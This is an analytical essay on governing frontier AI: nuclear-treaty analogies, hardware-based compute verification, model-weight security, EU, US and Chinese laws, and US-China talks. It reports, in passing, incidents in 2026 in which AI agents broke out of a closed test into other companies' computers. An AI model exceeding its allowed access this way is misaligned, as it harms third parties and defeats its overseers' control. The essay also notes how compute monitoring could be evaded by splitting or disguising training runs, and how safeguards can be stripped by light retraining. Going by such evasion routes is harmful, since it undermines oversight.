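States might have left AI to companies because an AI treaty would be impossible to verify. Debate over this explanation has mostly been about whether the nuclear regime can serve as a model.

Belfield's two main proposals closely copy the nuclear non-proliferation regime. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the NPT's export rules, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Access to chips would reward countries for joining, and because chips go out of date within a few years, a country could not simply stockpile them and leave.

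The agreement would need only a few suppliers at first: the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield concedes that it could provoke the old complaint against the NPT, that it creates two classes of state. Belfield also thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, doubt that states are frightened enough of AI. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what nuclear weapons do, but in mid-2023 there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Belfield answers that governments already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will produce the missing evidence. The hacking abilities and break-ins of 2026 have strengthened Belfield's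 argument, though they are nowhere near as serious as the bombing of Hiroshima.

A second dispute is whether AI depends on any ingredient that suppliers can withhold. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nothing in AI corresponds to plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers already get chips into China, a few firms' hold on the supply chain is temporary, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Belfield replies that training a frontier model is physical work, much like enriching uranium, and that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made are the relevant kind. The two sides differ mainly over how long the suppliers' advantage will last.

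Critics also point out that AI has no clear line between peaceful and military use. Klyman and Piliero write that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, but a model that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Belfield's scheme partly avoids this problem because it sorts training runs by size, not purpose. The threshold usually proposed is 10²⁶ calculations. But size is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold.

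AI Frontiers adds that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The article uses this difference against the nuclear model, but the difference also makes verification easier in one respect. A few hundred hidden chips would matter much less than one hidden bomb, so inspectors could tolerate small errors, as they did under New START. That would no longer hold if a future superintelligence gave its creator a lasting lead, which the article allows is possible.

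AI Frontiers, like Afina and Lewis, criticizes the nuclear model without arguing that companies should govern AI. Both suggest learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a medicine off the market.

### What hardware checks can do

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips by how close they are to working. These are some of them:

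| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power consumption, customs data, visits to data centres |
| Near term | A register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, locating a chip by its response time |
| Needs research | Counting calculations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, chips that stop working without a licence |
| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several governments approve them cryptographically |

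Locating a chip is the easiest of the newer methods to understand. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after *t* seconds means that the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. This could expose smuggling, but it does not reveal what the chip is computing.

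Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their training. A developer could also divide the work so that, in theory, the 5.8 × 10²³ calculations used to train BLOOM, one model discussed in the paper, would look like 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Start-ups have already trained modest models on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections.

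Ansari's main finding is that the checks a worldwide treaty most needs are the least developed. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip methods, and enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari thinks chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough to impose such features until about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. These dates rest on one researcher's reading of published work, and secret government projects may be further ahead.

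Ansari suggests that tampering with the chips should leave evidence, like a broken IAEA seal. The chips would not have to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory could take apart and alter a few, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using many of the same methods to stop any training run above a set size. It stresses that hardware limits are of little use without rules on who may exceed them and audits to catch evasion. Even if the chips worked perfectly, then, a worldwide limit would still need an institution with authority over its members.

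The difficulty of inspection is a poor explanation for governance by companies, because self-regulation makes inspection even harder. According to Ansari, companies acting voluntarily could use only a few of the 20 methods, such as their own cloud records and access controls. They could not realistically use methods that require new hardware or coordination between firms. A national regulator could do much more, because it can use methods that work today and has legal power over the companies on its territory. If verification were the main obstacle to a treaty, we would expect countries to pass national laws instead.

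Arms control also began with little more than satellite photographs, and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, as Lamberth and Scharre point out. They find that states most readily give up weapons that are not especially valuable. The political scientist Robert Trager went further in the CyberScoop article, saying that major powers have never agreed to limit a technology they considered very important to their security and could not replace. That may be too strong, given the ABM Treaty, but it suggests that a lack of political will has held back AI treaties at least as much as a lack of verification tools.

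### Chips can be counted, weights can be copied

Much of the disagreement about verification goes away when chips and models are treated separately. Advanced chips are physical objects made in a few factories, while a trained model is a file of weights that anyone who obtains it can copy.

The IAEA's accounting works because stolen nuclear material is missing when inspectors count it. The same method works for chips. If a data centre has declared 100,000 chips and inspectors find 98,000, they know that 2,000 are missing. But if someone copies a model's weights, the developer still has the original, so counting wouldn't reveal the theft. The best chance to detect it is while it is happening. Ansari notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make an unauthorised transfer easier to spot.

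Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. People who obtain them can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it originally. A chip regime could not limit who has the weights, though it would limit how many copies each holder could run at once, because running the model still requires chips.

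An agreement on chips could therefore slow the creation of new frontier models and show roughly who was building them. Keeping existing models out of the wrong hands, however, depends on security inside each company. A law can require developers to guard the model weights, but their own staff have to do the work, so no treaty can replace the developers' role.

### Fewer treaties of any kind

AI may also have arrived at a bad time for treaties. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) argues that formal international law is stagnating in quantity and quality, and that informal lawmaking is increasingly taking its place. The slowdown in new worldwide treaties began in the early 2000s. Informal lawmaking often involves people other than diplomats. The paper draws on 30 case studies by more than 40 scholars, in fields including finance, health, the environment and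 the internet.

Treaties take years to negotiate and are hard to amend, as the NPT shows, so informal agreements are appealing for a technology that changes every few months. They can also succeed. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that an arms control agreement's success seems to depend much less on its legal status than on reciprocity. One of their examples is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of governments that limits missile exports.

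Governments still make treaties. They adopted agreements on the arms trade and on mercury in 2013, on nuclear weapons in 2017, on life in the high seas in 2023, on cybercrime in 2024 and on pandemics in 2025. These agreements suggest that treaties remain possible, but they are weaker evidence that treaties bind the countries that matter most, because several of the most powerful states have stayed out of some of them.

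The slowdown in treaty-making also came too late to explain much of the narrowing. The superpowers chose a two-party format in 1972, before the slowdown, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group was already an informal club in the 1970s.

Informal bodies can include companies, but many do not. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a body of governments that review one another's compliance without a treaty. Ansari describes it as a possible model for overseeing AI computing. Private organisations make some international rules. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998, with governments mostly advising. The decline of treaties therefore makes it easier for companies to participate, but it does not favour them over informal groups of governments.

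### Why companies in particular

The advantage of small numbers, the difficulty of inspection and the decline of treaties could all have led to an informal agreement among three or four governments. Only private ownership of the technology explains why companies have a special role. It helps explain why governments need companies' cooperation, but it is a weaker explanation for why governments would let companies write the rules.

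The EU has placed legal duties on the developers of leading AI models, even though the same American companies own the models Europeans use, those models are just as hard to inspect, and treaties are just as slow. The US government has also used binding law against some of these companies when it wanted to, over chips in 2022 and over two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The US differed in choosing not to impose general safety rules. After that choice, the companies were the obvious parties to ask because the technology was privately owned.

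## Whether the scope has in fact narrowed

Control of dangerous technology has passed only partly from nearly all states to a few companies. To some extent, broad regimes have ended as narrow ones began, company rules have replaced public ones, and states have stopped negotiating, but none of these changes is complete.

### Stages or layers

The order of the four regimes depends on picking one example of each. CoCom began in 1949, 19 years before the NPT, so export controls came first, not third. Superpower arms control is about as old as the treaty. On 1 July 1968, the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that Washington and Moscow had agreed to discuss limits on their missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969, but they still opened four months before the treaty took effect. Companies were also writing rules for a dangerous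 technology long before modern AI. For example, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979.

| Year | Treaty open to nearly all states | Treaty limiting superpower arsenals | Export controls | Rules written by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | None | None | CoCom | None |
| 1975 | NPT | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement | CoCom and the Zangger Committee | None |
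| 2000 | NPT | START I, INF and ABM treaties | Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar | INPO's standards |
| Late 2023 | NPT | New START, without inspections | The same groups and the US chip controls | INPO's standards and the first AI pledges |
| December 2026 | NPT | None | The same groups and the US chip controls | INPO's standards and the White House Accord |

Superpower arms control is the only form of governance that has lapsed, and nothing narrower has replaced it. New START expired because the United States and Russia failed to replace it, and no company has taken over counting warheads. The regimes are therefore better described as coexisting than as succeeding one another.

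The four regimes govern two different technologies, so even "layers" wrongly suggests that they cover the same ground. Neither the chip controls nor the IAEA's inspections apply to both. Whether the scope seems to have narrowed therefore depends largely on which regimes are compared. Because governments own missiles and companies own chatbots, a history that starts with a missile treaty and ends with a chatbot pledge will show a shift from states to companies even if governance itself has not changed.

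Nuclear power stations are a closer match for commercial AI than missiles are, and American reactors have been subject to both public and private rules for more than four decades. Missiles are better compared with military AI, where governments are still the negotiating parties.

It is also fair to compare the two technologies at the same age. In 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the world had a failed plan for international control, an American law that kept nuclear secrets within the country, and a new export-control group. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has a signed treaty, an EU law with large fines, and dozens of national guidelines and statutes. By that measure, public rules came sooner for AI than for nuclear technology. But the result depends on the starting date. If modern AI began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests,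 it is 14 years old, and by that age nuclear technology already had the IAEA. AI also changes faster, so a four-year delay may do more harm.

### Binding law on AI developers

In July 2023, when seven companies gave the White House their first joint pledge, hardly any binding law was aimed at general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Several such laws now exist or will soon take effect:

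| Law | Who must obey it | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Document each model; for the larger ones, test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
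| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same large developers | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Companies that develop or deploy AI, with extra safety duties for the largest models | Assess and manage risks | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| China's generative AI measures of 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Pass a security assessment, register and control content | Suspension of the service, with fines under other laws |

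The EU's law gives officials the most power over the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order companies to fix problems, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the Office can also block a model from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion.

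The EU has delayed part of the AI Act, but the duties for general-purpose models remain in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment of July 2026 postponed most rules for "high-risk" systems. Systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The same amendment widened the AI Office's supervision and banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of identifiable people who have not consented. Developers of general-purpose models have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

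Enforcement began quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman, asked on 11 September about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the act applies.

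The act leaves room for that dispute. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a closed test into another company's computers fits neither description well. The office also relies on companies for much of its information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post, according to Yicai.

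California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for not following its own framework. The law gives no official the power to stop a model, but it has turned some of the voluntary promises of 2023 into legal duties, so in this case those promises did not displace law.

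But the company still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. A developer that chose the wording will often be able to argue for a reading that favors it. The $1 million fine is also small, since a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes.

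The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law.

The clearest case of company promises replacing a public duty is in US federal policy, where it happened because President Trump preferred them. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act requiring developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and officials have since relied on voluntary agreements for similar information. In December 2025, he also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

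China's rules restrict its developers more tightly than any American law does, but they mostly govern the content that models produce. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers a chatbot to the public. The national standard requires developers to build a bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The 2023 measures don't cover models that a company uses only internally. In November 2026 the government's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

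There is also one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. A government that ratifies it must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, the government may apply the treaty's provisions or take other measures of its own. It need not apply the treaty to national security, and the treaty does not cover defence. The treaty has no inspectors or fines, and the US has signed but not ratified it.

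### Governments without a frontier developer

The best count of what other governments have done comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence through its market, region or lawmaking. Their sample includes the EU, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the UK. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites rather than relying on summaries or news reports. They recorded each provision in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results.

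A review of 20 jurisdictions found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas reviewed, and 11 had them in all four. This is strong evidence against the idea that only companies now write rules for AI.

These provisions are much weaker evidence that governments constrain developers. Only 22 per cent were binding law, and 15 of the 20 binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Japan and Kenya had provisions in every area, but none were binding. Chile and Nigeria had only proposals, and South Africa had nothing after withdrawing a draft policy in April. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies that governments had set up to evaluate models could act on their findings. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four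 times as often as model capabilities, so officials usually have to wait for harm before they can enforce them.

Even the EU's rules are less binding than they appear. Much of the detail on managing severe risks is in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. A developer that followed an official EU standard would be legally presumed to comply with the act. Schwab and colleagues point out that following the code gives no such presumption and that no official standard for these models exists yet.

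The survey probably exaggerates how far ahead the EU is, because its categories come partly from the AI Act. It leaves out defence and voluntary company commitments, and it uses a hand-picked sample rather than a random one. The number of provisions also depends on how a law is divided into sections, so the 22 per cent figure is only a rough guide to how much of the law has force.

### Congress and the courts

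Congress could change the American position. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

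Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. They may get a better hearing in the new Congress after the Republican losses in November's elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

Companies are also trying to shape the law. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised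 to rewrite it. Amodei's public outline, six weeks later, was much stricter. It is hard to know whether criticism changed the company's position or the private draft showed what it would settle for.

A court might act before Congress does. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to halt development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Under that law a private group has to show that it lost money or property, but in 2023 California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by ruling that resources spent responding to an unfair practice can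 count as such a loss.

The remedy will be harder to obtain because a judge would have to find that training a powerful model is unfair to the public even though no statute forbids it, and then decide which models to stop. Four of the same companies also face the subscribers' suit over an alleged slowdown. For now, neither case requires them to do anything except defend themselves.

### Talks between states

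The United States and China held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed it again in September 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The proposal did not cover chip controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

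Later that week Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up the channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI". Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the small steps were worthwhile.

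The public statements do not require anyone to send a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the statements do not specify who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

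The superpowers had clearer terms. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The first limits on their missiles came in 1972, nine years after the hotline. A hotline can therefore be a first step toward a treaty, though most have not led to one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argues for holding regular talks before a crisis.

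Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since an officer who approves a hundred machine-selected targets in an hour would count as involved. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

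At the same summit, Trump said the US opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. China's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chip controls remained in dispute.

The United Nations has the widest membership but some of the weakest powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year on the evidence about AI, but the panel may not prescribe policy. The Assembly also created an annual dialogue among governments, with the first sessions set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. Governments don't have to act on the reports, although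 a shared account of the evidence could help them later, as the UN climate panel's reports did before the climate treaties.

The same month, India hosted the fourth summit in the series that produced the Seoul commitments. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China, endorsed its declaration. That was a diplomatic success after the 2025 Paris summit, where the US and Britain had refused to sign. But the Delhi declaration is voluntary and mainly concerns spreading the benefits of AI. Companies made separate voluntary promises there, such as publishing data on how people use their models.

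In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. A permanent body could give poorer countries a say they lack in arrangements run from Washington. Its powers would depend on a founding agreement, and the proposal places no duty on any government or developer. If China founded it without the US, the organization would leave out the country with most of the leading developers.

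Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact", which would state that humans must always keep control of AI and provide for independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact is so far only a negotiating aim. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That could delay binding rules in Britain while the government negotiates non-binding international ones.

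### The case that the narrowing is real

Someone who thinks governance has narrowed can accept nearly all of this and still object that it counts the wrong thing. The 20 jurisdictions in the survey qualified because they host no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues write that these jurisdictions have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. A Kenyan law, however good, cannot stop a training run in Texas. Only the US and China could stop most of the leading developers from training a model on their territory, and the US has no general law for doing so.

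Existing American laws impose duties more than limits. California can punish OpenAI under SB 53 for failing to report an incident, but the law sets no level of danger at which OpenAI would be barred from building or releasing a model. The EU can keep a model out of Europe, but the developer could still use it for research in San Francisco. So there are few binding limits on the companies with the most capable models, or on the government with the most power over them.

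Some analysts doubt that outside governments can change this. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who thinks that enforcing the EU's act against frontier developers is politically fragile and that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI. They also cite a Chatham House paper, which argues that real coordination is blocked as long as private companies hold the data on what models can do, and that it may take a cross-border crisis to change that.

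A related dispute is whether European law affects AI developers' practices outside Europe. After the EU passed its data protection law, many companies changed their systems worldwide because running two versions cost too much. AI may be different, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra paperwork only for Europe. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that building one safe model is cheaper than building a separate one for each market. It seems that measures taken during training will carry over to other markets, but documents and incident reports will not.

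The history supports the argument for narrowing less than its supporters may want, because the NPT also constrained the strongest parties least. The United States and Russia did limit their own arsenals through separate bilateral treaties, but the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026, and AI has never had an equivalent. The strongest parties now face few limits on either technology, and companies did not cause that in either case.

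### Evidence that could decide between the readings

Cases where a public rule conflicts with a company's wishes would be better evidence than the number of laws, which can't settle the question because it could rise sharply under either reading.

One test is who decides to hold back a model. In 2026 Anthropic made that decision in April and November, and the Commerce Department made it in June. If public rules are being added on top of private ones, governments should make a growing share of these decisions, under published criteria, once the EU's powers and perhaps an American law are in use. If companies still make nearly all of them in 2028, the extra laws will have changed little for the most advanced models. However, only a few such decisions become public each year, and a company may hold a model back because it expects the government to order it to.

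The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic should provide evidence sooner. If the Office orders a change and either company alters its model for users everywhere, a government with no frontier developer of its own will have constrained one. The sceptics' case would be stronger if the company only filed more documents, if it withdrew the model from Europe and carried on elsewhere, or if an American tariff threat made the Commission back down.

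In Washington, the test is whether Congress gives a regulator the power to block a model and leaves state rules in force. A weak federal law that cancelled California's would add a statute but reduce the number of governments with a say. The Super Intelligence Force's report, due in February, should show whether the administration wants to turn the accord into law.

A published list of incidents that require the US and China to warn each other would be the first sign of a real obligation. Even without such a list, the next serious break-in will test whether the other government hears about it through the channel or from a company's blog, as the EU did in July.
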